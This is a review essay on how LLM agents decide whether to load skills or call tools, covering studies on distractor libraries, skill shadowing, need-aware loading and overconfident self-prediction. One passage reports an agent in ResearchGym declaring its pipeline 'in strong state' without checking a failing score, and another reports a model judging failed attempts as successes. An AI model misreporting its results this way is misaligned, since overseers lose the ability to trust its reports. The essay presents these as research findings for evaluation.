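A capable agent can also often complete a task without the relevant skill. The three open-weight models passed an average of 29.2% of the 82 tasks with no skills, 51.6% with only the relevant skills and 38.6% after the researchers added 1,000 distractors. The distractors removed 13.0 of the 22.4 percentage points gained from the relevant skills, or nearly three-fifths. The same calculation isn't possible for Claude because the proprietary test didn't include runs without skills. Claude may have worked around the missing skills or may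 never have needed them for most of those tasks.

Agents don't seem to need every relevant skill when a task has many. On tasks with four or more, the open-weight models' recall fell from 58.8% to 14.8%, but their pass rate fell by only 5 points, to 41.7%. On tasks with a single relevant skill, recall fell from 91.9% to 38.0% and the pass rate fell by 15.3 points, to 38.5%. An agent that misses its only relevant skill has no other advice to use, whereas skills in a larger set may overlap or cover steps the model already knows.

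### Loading nothing or loading the wrong skill

*More Skills, Worse Agents?* (Song and Wei, 2026), a workshop study, found a larger effect on task success with smaller libraries. Song and Wei tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on SkillsBench tasks, first with only the relevant skills and then with libraries of 52, 102 and 202 skills. For each model, they kept only the tasks where each skill improved that model's pass rate by at least 4 points, which left 21 tasks for Haiku and 17 for Sonnet. Averaged over both models, the pass rate fell 8 points with 52 skills, 14 with 102 and 21 with 202.

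They attribute most of the decline to "skill shadowing", in which other skills keep the agent from choosing the right one. The term covers both loading nothing and loading the wrong skill, and the two models failed in different ways. With 202 skills installed, Haiku loaded nothing in 65.9% of runs, up from 19.1% with only the relevant skills, and loaded a distractor in 4.8%. Sonnet loaded nothing in 4.5% of runs but loaded at least one distractor in 14%.

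Their calculation first divides the runs into types. Multiplying each type's share of runs by its pass rate and adding the results gives the overall pass rate. Haiku's figures were as follows.

| What Haiku loaded | Share, relevant skills only | Share, 202 skills | Pass rate, relevant skills only | Pass rate, 202 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only relevant skills | 80.9% | 29.3% | 43% | 34% |
| Nothing | 19.1% | 65.9% | 12% | 3% |
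| At least one distractor | 0% | 4.8% | | 0% |

Song and Wei write the total drop in the pass rate as the sum of two parts:

drop = Σ π★(ρ★ − ρ) + Σ (π★ − π)ρ

Here π is the share of runs of each type, and ρ is the pass rate for that type. Starred values are for the small library and unstarred values are for the large one. The first sum measures worse performance within each type of run, which the paper attributes to the longer context. The second measures the shift of runs from one type to another, which the paper calls the shadowing effect.

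For Haiku, the first sum is 0.191 × (0.12 − 0.03) + 0.809 × (0.43 − 0.34), or about 9 points. The second is about 16 points with these rounded figures (17 in the study). The share of runs in which Haiku loaded nothing grew by 46.8 points, and those runs passed 31 points less often than runs with only relevant skills. That accounts for 0.468 × 0.31, or about 14.5 of the 16 points. Wrong loads account for 0.048 × 0.34, or about 1.6. Failure to load therefore explains roughly nine-tenths of the shadowing effect for Haiku.

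The evidence from Sonnet is weaker. Of its estimated 15-point drop, 11 points come from worse performance within each type of run and 4 from shadowing, and neither part is statistically distinguishable from zero. The finding that shadowing matters more than the longer context therefore depends mainly on the Haiku results. The counts of wrong loads are also uncertain. A list of frequent mistakes at the largest library size includes 109 runs in which the agent's first choice was a distractor, but the reported shares imply that agents loaded any distractor in only about 44 runs.

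These calculations divide up the drop but don't prove what caused each part. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (Zhang, 2026), a review of how researchers evaluate skills, explains that comparing runs with and without a skill is not a causal test if the agent decided when to use it, because the tasks in the two groups may differ in difficulty. That seems to have happened here, since Sonnet passed every run in which it loaded nothing from the libraries of 52 and 102 skills, while Haiku passed very few such runs. The low pass rates after wrong loads also don't establish how much harm the wrong skills did. Measuring that would require making an agent load a particular distractor and comparing the result with the same task without it.

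The choice of distractors may affect whether agents more often load the wrong skill or load nothing. Song and Wei built their largest library from the skills for all SkillsBench tasks, so some distractors came from closely related tasks. On a task that involved counting coins in a Mario video, agents often chose *video-frame-extraction*, which was written for other tasks, instead of the task's own skills for handling video and counting objects. Randomly chosen distractors are less likely to be this closely related to the task. Han, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Use*, sampled distractors at random for libraries of 10, 20 and 30 skills in Claude Code. Wrong loads stayed below a few percent, and in nearly all of the additional failures the agent loaded nothing. Most of the decline appeared between one skill and ten, with little change after that, so even a fairly ordinary collection can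 cause some of these failures.

In their main comparison, Han and colleagues also found that the harness can make a large difference to how often a model loads the relevant skill. Kimi-K2.6 loaded it in 33.7% of runs in Claude Code and 70.6% in Codex, and GLM-5.1 in 32.4% and 70.6%. GPT-5.5 loaded it in about 97% of runs in both. Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1 can therefore recognize relevant skills more often than they load them in Claude Code. Part of the cause may be how the harness presents the skill list or the load action, which the masking and planning experiments didn't vary.

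## Do agents load skills more often on tasks they would otherwise fail?

Low loading rates would matter less if agents loaded skills more often on tasks they can't do alone, which is called need-aware loading. In *Skill Retrieval Augmentation for Agentic AI*, Su, Long and colleagues (2026) found almost no sign of it. Across their eight models combined, the loading rate was 36.9% both on tasks the models could solve without help and on tasks they couldn't.

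### The SRA-Bench tasks and skills

Su and colleagues built their benchmark, SRA-Bench, from 5,400 tasks in six existing datasets. Most are short questions with a single correct answer.

| Source | What a relevant skill covers | Tasks | Relevant skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| TheoremQA | A theorem | 747 | 320 |
| LogicBench | A pattern of logical reasoning | 760 | 19 |
| ToolQA | A workflow for looking things up with tools | 1,430 | 14 |
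| MedCalc-Bench | A medical calculator | 1,100 | 55 |
| CHAMP | A concept from competition mathematics | 223 | 89 |
| BigCodeBench | A software library | 1,140 | 139 |

A language model drafted the 636 relevant skills, and experts corrected the drafts and removed anything that would give away an answer. The researchers mixed these skills with 25,626 public ones from the web, for a total of 26,262.

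Six open-weight models attempted every task in five ways. Three of the ways use BM25, a keyword search that ranks skills by the words they share with the task. The table shows the average scores of two of the models.

| How the model gets a skill | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|
| No skill | 47.8% | 53.3% |
| Agent's choice: it sees the names and descriptions of the top 50 search results and may load skills or ignore them | 48.5% | 59.9% |
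| Top result: the full text of the first search result goes into the context | 52.7% | 56.2% |
| Forced selection: the model must pick one of the same 50 skills, and its full text goes into the context | 59.2% | 62.8% |
| Right skill supplied | 64.4% | 67.5% |

Forced selection had a higher average score than the agent's choice for all six models, and it scored higher in 30 of the 36 model-dataset pairs. But when the researchers put the full text of up to eight search results into the context, scores usually fell after the first few results, while scores held up better on longer lists when agents chose for themselves.

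Llama-3.3-70B gained almost nothing when it could choose whether to load a skill, because it loaded one on only 11.1% of tasks. On the medical calculations, it loaded one on 0.9% of tasks and scored 59.5%, compared with 79.4% when it was forced to select a skill and 79.7% when it was given the right one. Yet it could usually identify the right calculator, ranking it first among the 50 candidates on 89.5% of these tasks when ranking was all it had to do. Liu and colleagues found the same gap between naming skills and loading them.

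The first two rows of the table differ in more than loading. On the medical calculations, Llama-3.3-70B scored 5.6 points higher when it could choose whether to load a skill than when it had no skills, even though it loaded one on fewer than 1% of tasks. The skill descriptions or the different prompt may have helped.

### Two tests of loading behaviour

Su and colleagues then tested what agents' decisions to load skills depended on, adding GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.1. The first test compares tasks where the 50 search results included a relevant skill with tasks where they didn't. The second uses only the 4,520 tasks whose results did include one, and compares tasks the model had solved without skills with tasks it had failed without them. Each cell gives the share of tasks on which the model loaded any skill.

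| Model | Relevant skill listed | None listed | Solved unaided | Failed unaided | Failed minus solved, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 21.8% | 16.9% | 23.6% | 20.8% | −2.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.7% | 64.1% | 84.5% | 69.4% | −15.1 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 30.4% | 17.3% | 28.0% | 32.1% | +4.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.2% | 14.3% | 21.4% | 21.0% | −0.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 10.4% | 14.5% | 10.7% | 10.1% | −0.6 |
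| Qwen3-235B | 57.8% | 35.3% | 59.5% | 56.0% | −3.5 |
| GLM-5.1 | 43.5% | 8.2% | 45.0% | 41.5% | −3.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.6% | 3.6% | 34.4% | 40.2% | +5.8 |

GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.1 did well on the first test because they rarely loaded a skill when none on the list was relevant. What was on the list had much less effect on whether most of the open-weight models loaded a skill.

On the second test, only GPT-5.4 and Mistral loaded skills more often on tasks they failed unaided. Su and colleagues describe the rates as similar for every model, which slightly understates GPT-5.4's difference of 5.8 points. If we treat the tasks as independent, the standard error of that difference is about 1.5 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The effect is still small, and GPT-5.4 loaded nothing on about 60% of the tasks it failed unaided, although a relevant skill was on the list.

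These results also give one factor in the chain of probabilities, the chance that an agent loads a visible skill on a task it would otherwise fail. Counting only loads of a relevant skill, that chance was 37.0% for GPT-5.4 and 38.0% for GLM-5.1. The largest drop among the eight models was Llama-3.1-8B's, from 59.7% on tasks it could solve to 54.0% on tasks it couldn't, which is far smaller than the drop from a half to a fifth in the earlier invented example.

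### What the mixture of datasets hides

The second test pools six very different kinds of task, which can distort the comparison. Llama-3.1-8B loaded a skill on 2.9% of ToolQA tasks and on at least 86% of tasks from every other source. It also failed 83% of the ToolQA tasks when working unaided, so these tasks make up much of its failed group and lower that group's loading rate.

Llama-3.1-8B's apparent preference for loading skills it doesn't need is probably just an effect of combining the six datasets. Even if the model loaded skills equally often on tasks it could and couldn't solve unaided within each dataset, its loading rates and unaided scores across the six would still produce a difference of about −16 points, close to the −15.1 in the table.

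For Qwen3-235B, the same calculation predicts a difference of −12 points, but the observed difference was only −3.5. Among tasks from the same dataset, the model probably loaded skills somewhat more often when it needed help. The differences for the other four open-weight models were also higher than predicted, by roughly 3 to 8 points. The calculation is approximate because it uses all 5,400 tasks rather than the 4,520 in the test, but it suggests that these models respond to need, though only weakly. The same check isn't possible for GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.1, which were not part of the score comparison. GPT-5.4's loading rate ranged from 0.4% on LogicBench to 74.7% on the medical calculations, so the mix of datasets could have moved its result in either direction.

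Some tasks may also be in the wrong group by chance, because the models ran with some randomness and a model can fail once on a task it usually solves. Such misplaced tasks make the two loading rates more similar.

### Topical match as an explanation

If need has so little influence, agents may instead be loading a skill when its description resembles the request. This fits GPT-5.4's pattern of loading skills more often on medical tasks than on logic tasks. A request for a medical calculation often contains the same terms as the description of the right calculator, while a logic puzzle rarely names the rule that solves it. The keyword search also did better on medical tasks, placing a relevant skill in its top ten for 69.2% of them, compared with 36.1% of the logic tasks. But Llama-3.3-70B loaded skills on 32.6% of logic tasks and almost never on medical ones, so a close match isn't always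 enough to make an agent load a skill.

*Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (2026) offers more direct evidence. On a benchmark called AutoBench, an agent that wasn't told to load anything loaded its skill in 21 to 79 of 120 runs, depending on which version of the skill it had. The paper concludes that the skill's description largely determines whether the agent loads it. The kind of task stayed the same, so a difference in need can't explain the nearly fourfold range. Wording therefore matters a great deal, but a model could respond to both wording and need.

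### Asking the model directly

Guo, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Strategy-Level RSI for Skill-Augmented Agents*, explicitly asked a newer model, GPT-5.6 Terra, whether to load a skill. For each of 160 LogicBench and MedCalc-Bench tasks from SRA-Bench, the model saw the task and the full text of the relevant skill, and had to answer "load" or "abstain".

The agent chose to load the skill on 158 of the 160 tasks, although it could solve 131 of them without it. Loading raised the number solved to 146. A rule based on records of earlier runs with and without each skill also solved 146, but it loaded skills on only 42 tasks and used about a third fewer tokens.

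GPT-5.4 had loaded almost no skills on LogicBench. The contrast may come partly from the change of model, but the set-up also differed, since Terra had only one skill to consider and could already read all of it. Both models mostly stuck to a default, whether or not they needed help. Terra's default wasted tokens, whereas an agent that rarely loads skills misses answers it could have got right.

### Do models call tools when they need them?

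In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) studied the same decision for calculators and web search, and measured need more carefully than Su and colleagues did. They had each model answer every question ten times without a tool, and counted the tool as necessary if the model failed even once. The questions were 4,000 arithmetic problems, where the model could call a calculator, and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test of factual reliability, where it could search the web.

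The study's main result is that models called a tool they didn't need, or failed to call one they needed, on 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic questions and 30.8% to 41.8% of TruthfulQA questions. But a model can make many such errors and still call tools more often when it needs them. The next table, calculated from the study's counts, shows how often each model called the tool.

| Model | Arithmetic, tool needed | Arithmetic, not needed | TruthfulQA, tool needed | TruthfulQA, not needed |
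|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 75.8% | 44.6% | 32.1% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 30.3% | 15.2% | 40.2% | 33.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.8% | 14.1% | 43.0% | 20.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.2% | 31.3% | 26.1% | 17.5% |

In seven of the eight comparisons, the model called the tool more often when it needed it, which partly contradicts the SRA-Bench finding. Topical match can't explain the difference in the arithmetic results, because a calculator is equally on topic for every problem. The models may have been reacting to visible signs of difficulty, such as long numbers, rather than to a sense of their own limits. Requests that call for a skill often lack such signs. The models are also small, and a calculator is easier to judge than a skill because its purpose is obvious without opening it.

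In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested six Qwen3 and Llama models on tasks of graded difficulty and found that they called tools too often. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. The same model loaded a skill on only 11.1% of SRA-Bench tasks, so a model can call tools readily and still rarely load skills.

Telling the models that tools were expensive and should be used sparingly reduced calls even on tasks where they needed tools. Averaged over the six models, calls fell by 0.55 per task on easy tasks and by 0.35 on hard ones, where the models could rarely succeed without a tool. Accuracy on the hard tasks dropped by 11.1 points.

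### Need in the model's internal state

Both teams also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from a model's internal activations whether the model would need the tool. Sun and colleagues' probe used the activations from just before the model began its answer. Given one task that needed a tool and one that didn't, it ranked them correctly 89% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. Cheng and colleagues' probes worked fairly well on arithmetic and less well on TruthfulQA.

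When Cheng and colleagues used the probe to force or block calls by Qwen3-8B on new arithmetic problems, wrong decisions fell from 41.6% to 9.4%. They argue that the models mostly recognize their need but fail to act on it. The intervention shows that the activations contain useful information, but not that the model treats it as a judgement about what it can do. A probe could succeed by detecting how hard the problem looks.

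### Stated need and actual need

Su and colleagues' second test compares loading with failure rather than with the model's own estimate of its chances of success. An agent that loaded a skill whenever that estimate was low could still fail the test if it often overestimated its chances.

In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked seven models whether they needed help with a task, checked whether they did, and recorded whether they called a tool when one was available. The models differed in how closely their tool calls matched their reported need. GPT-OSS-120B mostly called tools when it had reported needing help, while GPT-5.5 sometimes called them after reporting that it didn't need any.

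One of their tasks was to describe 500 people, places and other subjects taken from real chat logs. GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 for factual accuracy without web search and 0.86 when it had to search every time. When it could choose, it searched for 32% of the subjects and scored 0.85. With hindsight, searching for the right 39% would have given 0.94, though that figure is somewhat inflated by luck because it takes the better of two results for each subject. Even so, GPT-5.5 searched about as often as it should have and gained no accuracy, which suggests that it often searched for the wrong subjects.

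A model that needs help doesn't always benefit from it, however. By Wu and colleagues' standard, GPT-OSS-120B needed help with 350 of the 500 subjects, but searching improved its answer for only 154 of them. Of the 150 descriptions that were already good, searching made 48 worse. Skills must also fail to help on some SRA-Bench tasks, since Llama-3.3-70B still failed more than a third of the tasks with the right skill supplied. An agent loses nothing by not loading a skill on a task it would fail either way, so a perfect loading policy would not load a skill on every task the model fails without one.

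GPT-5.5 also misjudged when it needed help, requesting it for subjects it could already handle and declining it for subjects it got wrong. If it had acted on its judgement for the subjects it got wrong, it would have skipped searches it needed.

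## Why do skills fail against mistakes made with confidence?

An agent that loads a skill only when it expects to need one will not load it when it wrongly expects to succeed without it. If agents work this way, skills are least likely to load when a model makes a confident error, meaning a mistake in an answer it treats as very probably right. A simple decision rule shows how much harm this could do and where the argument is weak.

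### A decision rule for loading

Suppose that an agent loads a skill if

q × r × L > c

Here q is the agent's estimate of its chance of failing without the skill, r is the chance that the skill prevents the failure, L is the loss from failing, and c is what loading the skill uses, mostly tokens and time. The rule is only a model of the decision. Nobody has shown that a network computes anything like it, and it leaves out the harm that a bad skill can do.

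If r = 0.8, L = 100 and c = 2, loading is worthwhile when q is above 0.025. An agent that estimates its chance of failure at 0.01 expects the skill to save 0.01 × 0.8 × 100 = 0.8, which is less than c, so it doesn't load the skill. That decision is correct given the estimate, but if the agent really fails 40% of such tasks, the estimate is forty times too low. The skill would have saved 32 on average, so the agent has given up an expected net gain of 30.

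A value of 0.8 for r is generous. On SkillsBench, skills closed only about a quarter of the gap to a perfect score. Guo and colleagues ran 199 tasks three ways, and agents passed 81.4% with no skill, 83.4% with the right skill and 78.4% with a similar but wrong one. The right skill repaired a net total of about 11% of the failures. If r is 0.25, the agent should load the skill only when q is above 0.08, and the gain it gives up in the example falls from 30 to 8.

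Language models seem to decide in roughly this way when someone asks them to. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of contracts, each to solve one Python task. A model that accepted gained $1 if it succeeded and lost $1 if it failed. Models also stated their chance of success with each decision. Their choices fitted these estimates, with some extra caution about risk, but the estimates were too high, so the models often chose badly. This supports the form of the rule, though a contract forces the model to decide, while an agent at work can carry on without ever considering whether to load a skill.

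Now suppose an agent would fail 30 tasks without a skill. It is in doubt on 10 of them and confident on the other 20. It loads the skill 90% of the time when in doubt and 10% of the time when confident.

| | Failures without the skill | Loads | Failures averted at r = 0.8 | Averted if the skill always loads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In doubt | 10 | 9 | 7.2 | 8 |
| Confident | 20 | 2 | 1.6 | 16 |
| Total | 30 | 11 | 8.8 | 24 |

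Forced loading would avert 15.2 more failures, 14.4 of them cases where the agent was confident. Improving the skill's description until the agent loaded the skill whenever it was unsure would avert less than one more failure.

### What the agent can notice

A confident agent can still load a skill if something other than doubt prompts it to. It helps to sort failures by what signals trouble and when that signal appears.

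| Where the cue is | Example | What a description can refer to |
|---|---|---|
| In the request | The user asks for code that uses an unfamiliar library | The library's name |
| In the work | A command returns an error message | The error |
| Nowhere the agent looks | The agent invents a fact, or says a job succeeded without checking | Not the agent's doubt, because it has none |

A cue in the request works even when the model is confident in its mistake. A model may be sure of its code when it uses a Google library that Google has since replaced, but if the request mentions Gemini, the model can still match that word to the description of Google's skill.

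Hidden failures are harder to prevent. A fact-checking skill might have this description: "Verifies names, dates, version numbers and sources. Use when unsure." An agent writing installation instructions needs a version number and readily comes up with a wrong one. Because it doesn't feel unsure, it leaves the skill closed and writes down the wrong number. The condition in the description depends on the same estimate, q, that is wrong. The skill would load for numbers the agent doubts, including some correct ones, but not for false numbers it believes.

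The author could instead write "Use before stating any version number". The agent can tell whether it is about to state one, however sure it feels. It would often load the skill when its number was already right, but by the rule this is still worthwhile if more than 2.5% of its numbers are wrong. The agent would also still have to remember the condition at the right moment.

Some cues appear only at a later step. *SkillAny* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026; not the Li of *SkillsBench*) describes a web agent that learns short procedures from its successful tasks and searches its library again at every step. The search gives equal weight to the task and the current web page. In one task, the agent had to set the homepage address on its profile on GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The library contained a skill for this, but the agent was on a page that listed projects, so the search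 returned skills for browsing projects instead. The right skill would have matched the current page only after the agent had reached the profile settings.

Which skills an agent needs can depend on where it is in a task. When GPT-4.1 used short procedures on shopping sites, it succeeded on 27.4% of tasks if the system chose skills once at the start, and on 34.6% if the system chose again at every step. The second method also ranked skills differently, so better timing may not explain the whole gain. The agent's confidence played no part in this failure, since a search step decided which skills it saw. An ordinary agent can load a skill at any step, but only if it considers the skill list again when the need arises.

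### From doubt as a trigger to confident errors

Around 2023, before agent skills existed, some systems began to use low confidence as a trigger, looking up documents for a language model only when it gave low probabilities to the words it was writing. The reasoning was that models make things up when they lack knowledge, and that this lack shows up as uncertainty.

*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) reported that models give some false answers with high certainty, that the same false answers recur in different settings, and that existing methods for reducing errors did little about them. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) separated a model's knowledge from its certainty. They asked Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B trivia questions directly and kept those that a model repeatedly answered correctly. They then put the same questions in other prompts that could lead the model into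 a mistake. Between 9% and 43% of the resulting errors came with high certainty, even though the model had repeatedly answered those questions correctly when asked directly.

These are small models from 2024 or earlier. Still, their errors make it harder to see where a skill is needed, because the model has the relevant information. A skill author who asked it for the fact directly would get the correct answer and might conclude that it needed no skill.

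The closest experiment to "use when unsure" is in *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026), which tested newer models on questions about words that a document uses in a special sense. In one example, a contract defines "Trademarks" as only the names on an attached list, and another clause tells the distributor to report unauthorized use of the Trademarks. The model is asked whether the distributor must report a similar name that isn't on the list. GPT-5.6 Terra answered wrongly without the definition and correctly with it. A reader who sees only the reporting clause has no reason to suspect that the word has a narrow meaning.

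Wu and Xiao also invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group so they could control how familiar each word looked. The next table shows how often two models answered wrongly without the definitions.

| Kind of word | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Common word with a new meaning | 44.2% | 36.5% |
| Invented word | 25.3% | 12.7% |
| Common word with its usual meaning | 14.8% | 4.2% |

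Both models did worse on familiar words with new meanings than on invented words they could not have seen before. An invented word looks strange, which may make a model rely more on the surrounding text. A redefined common word leaves no such sign in the request (see the table of cues).

The researchers then checked whether DeepSeek V4 Flash gave any sign of its errors. They used the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher doubt score than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On redefined common words, disagreement among ten repeated answers scored 0.56 and the model's stated confidence scored 0.46. On the other two kinds of word, the scores were somewhat better, between 0.60 and 0.72.

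Asking again also failed to expose many errors. The model first answered 761 questions and got 229 wrong. On 93 of those (41%), it gave the same wrong answer in all ten further attempts. A harness that supplied the definition only when repeated answers disagreed would therefore have left at least those 93 errors uncorrected.

Supplying the definition every time corrected 209 of the 229 errors and made 6 correct answers wrong, which corresponds to an r of about 0.91. When the model wrote its own definition from memory, it corrected 86 errors but made 79 correct answers wrong, a net gain of only 7. This is a reason to doubt that telling a model to think harder can replace loading the skill. In real contracts, the source's definition corrected only about half of the errors. A model drafted the answer key, and when two other models checked 20 contract questions, both agreed with the key on only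 13, so some of those errors may not have been errors.

One model in the study, Jev from the company TypeSafe AI, reports a confidence score with each answer. Without definitions, the score separated its right and wrong answers to contract questions with an AUROC of 0.64. With a short explanation of the term, the AUROC rose to 0.87. The explanation also changed which questions Jev got wrong, so the two figures are based on different sets of errors. But if the pattern holds for skills, a model's confidence is most informative after it has loaded the skill's text, which is too late to help it decide whether to load it.

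*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), an audit of a language model that runs on users' own devices, found repeated answers more helpful. The model's confident errors looked no different from its confident correct answers, but asking the same question several times revealed a difference. Invented facts may vary between attempts, while a misreading of a familiar word stays the same. *Code-MUE* (2026) gives an example of a stable misreading in programming. An older model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, was asked for code to return the "even digits" between two integers, an ambiguous request. Its attempts agreed almost perfectly, but the solution failed the tests.

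A second model can catch some of these errors. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that disagreement between models helped identify wrong answers that a single model gave consistently. But two models can make the same mistake. On the invented vocabularies, DeepSeek V4 Flash also failed 78% of the questions that GPT-6 Astra failed, while Wu and Xiao would expect 29% if the models' errors were unrelated.

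### How well agents predict their own success

A failed task is more complicated than a wrong answer to one question, because the agent has many chances to notice that something is wrong. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked agents to predict whether another agent running the same model would succeed on each of 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of large changes to real software. The predicting agent could read the code but not run it. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, asked three other models to predict success from the task description alone. Their tasks came from TBLite, a set of 100 command-line tasks, and each model attempted every task 32 times.

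The next table, calculated from the two studies, turns the predictions made before any work into values of q.

| Model | Tasks | Average predicted failure rate (q) | Actual failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | SWE-bench Pro | 30% | 65% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | SWE-bench Pro | 1% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | SWE-bench Pro | 36% | 73% |
| GLM-5.2 | TBLite | 14% | 27% |
| Tmax-9B | TBLite | 23% | 45% |
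| Qwen3.5-9B | TBLite | 20% | 58% |

Every model failed at least about twice as often as it predicted. GLM-5.2, the strongest of the three on TBLite, was also the least overconfident there. Barkan and colleagues found no such general trend in older models. Among those, the newer Claude models overestimated themselves less, but the newer GPT and Llama models didn't.

Given these numbers, overconfidence alone would not stop most of the models from loading a skill. With the values used earlier, an agent should load a skill whenever q is above 2.5%, and only Gemini 3 Pro's average is below that. Overconfidence would stop the other five only if they also expected little from the skill. If an agent thought a skill had a 5% chance of preventing the failure, it would load the skill only when q was above 40%. None of the six models has an average estimate that high, though five of them actually fail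 more than 40% of the time.

The argument is stronger if the agent judges one step at a time. Suppose a job has 15 independent steps and the agent gives each a 2% chance of going wrong. It would put its chance of failing the whole job at 26%, close to GPT-5.2-Codex's average. But a skill that covers a single step addresses only a 2% risk, which is under the threshold. The agent could therefore judge that the job may well fail and still see no reason to load any particular skill. Neither study collected estimates for individual steps, so this is only a possibility.

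The predictions also barely separated the tasks the agents would fail from those they would solve. For predictions made before work began, Kaddour and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.62 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.64 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.53 for Gemini 3 Pro. Surprisingly, all three scores were lower when the agents reviewed a finished solution, at 0.58, 0.55 and 0.51, though with 100 tasks the drops could be due to chance.

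One of their examples shows how a cue can disappear. An agent had to support a new dark-mode setting in the web browser qutebrowser. Before starting, it estimated a 45% chance of success and said the main risk was not knowing the exact name of a browser engine setting, which a skill could supply. After reading a plausible solution, another agent running the same model gave it an 82% chance of success, but the solution failed. In Suvarna and colleagues' study, Qwen3.5-9B gave itself only an 18% chance on a task about registering a machine-learning model, and it solved the task in 1 of 32 attempts. But when it judged those attempts afterwards, it scored 31 of them as successes.

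An agent can also report success without looking at the result. *ResearchGym* (2026) describes a run in which an agent was trying to improve a method for training a program by trial and error. The agent wrote "Pipeline is in strong state" when its average score was about 17, against 3,395 for the method it was supposed to beat. It had just changed the code and hadn't compared the two scores. Comparing them would have given it an obvious cue that it had failed, which is a reason to use hooks and other checks that run whether or not the agent has doubts.

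Growing doubt during a task is also an unreliable sign that an agent needs a skill. Kaddour and colleagues asked for new predictions of success a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% to 17%, and GPT-5.2-Codex's from 67% to 47%. Estimates fell by nearly the same amount whether the task later succeeded or failed. An agent that loaded skills when it lost confidence would therefore load more of them late in a task, but hardly more often on the tasks that needed them. When Barkan and colleagues questioned the working model itself, Claude Sonnet models instead grew more confident during their tasks. The studies used different models, benchmarks and ways of asking, so it is unclear why their results differ.

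Prompting agents to doubt a solution doesn't always help either. When Kaddour and colleagues told reviewing agents to look for bugs, GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its confidence by 11 points for correct solutions and 12 points for incorrect ones. Claude and Gemini lowered theirs more for incorrect solutions, but the difference was not statistically significant. An agent with uniformly lower confidence would load more skills, including those it needed, but it would be no better at identifying which ones it needed.

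### Separating self-confidence from trust in a skill

In *Know When to Trust the Skill*, Unlu (2026) proposes that an agent keep separate estimates of how well it can do without help and how far it can trust the skill. These correspond roughly to q and r in the decision rule. The proposed system, MESA-S, also gives each skill a card with fields for when to apply it, how far to trust its source, and a quick test of whether the agent needs it, which the agent runs before loading the skill's full text. Another component reviews only the failures that the agent made with high confidence and updates the cards for the skills involved.

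That component directly targets confident errors, but Unlu didn't test it. The experiment ran seven versions of a prompt on Gemini 3.1 Pro, using 150 fixed test items. The full system got every item right, while a plain prompt got a third right. The system also got every item right without the separate confidence estimates, so the experiment provides no evidence that they help. Unlu acknowledges this and claims support only for the quick test and the check on a skill's source.

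The items on the limits of knowledge also offered easy cues. They included requests for current stock prices and recent news, where the wording shows that the model needs to look something up. Another set tested whether the agent would refuse malicious or outdated skills, which is the opposite problem from failing to use a good one. In Unlu's formula, high self-confidence still counts in favour of answering directly, so an agent that was wrongly sure of itself would be inclined to skip the skill.

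### If loading doesn't depend on need

All of this assumes that an agent's expectation of failure influences whether it loads a skill. The agent may instead load skills according to how well a description matches the request, or how easily it finds the right one in a long list. In that case, confidence wouldn't explain why it leaves skills unused, and it would miss them just as often on tasks where it was unsure of itself.

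Several results favour this explanation. When Liu, Chen and Zhang added 1,000 irrelevant skills, agents loaded far fewer of the relevant ones on the same tasks. The agents had no obvious reason to become more confident about those tasks, so the longer list must account for most of the drop. The AutoBench results showed that wording has a large effect too. In another test in *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?*, an automatic method for rewriting skills produced one version from customer-service tasks and another from AutoBench. On the customer-service tasks, agents loaded the customer-service version in 60 of 75 runs and the AutoBench version in 2 of 75. The AutoBench version was probably less useful for those tasks, so wording may not explain the whole difference.

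Models also rarely decline a skill when they have to choose explicitly. *When Does a Skill Add Value?* (2026) asked models directly whether to use a skill, in 15 combinations of system and benchmark. In 14 of them, the models answered yes on over 91% of tasks. The exception was DeepSeek V4 Flash on spreadsheet tasks, at 44.4%. If confidence regularly suppressed loading, we would expect more refusals. Working agents may leave a skill unused because they never get as far as deciding whether to use it. Answering yes to a direct question also takes very little work, which makes c close to zero.

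A study by Cho and Park, which Zhang reviews, supports the same conclusion. Agents succeeded more often on tasks where they retrieved a skill than on tasks where they didn't. But on the tasks where they retrieved one, they did worse than in runs of the same tasks with skills disabled, so those tasks were evidently easier to begin with. Agents that loaded skills because they correctly expected to fail would have loaded them on the harder tasks.

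Confidence could still affect whether agents load skills, even though Su and colleagues found equal loading rates on solved and failed tasks. Suppose an agent is in doubt on a third of the tasks it would fail and a third of those it would solve. If it loads skills 90% of the time when in doubt and 10% when confident, it will load them on about 37% of both groups. Confidence then strongly affects when the agent loads skills, but its loading rate is unrelated to need.

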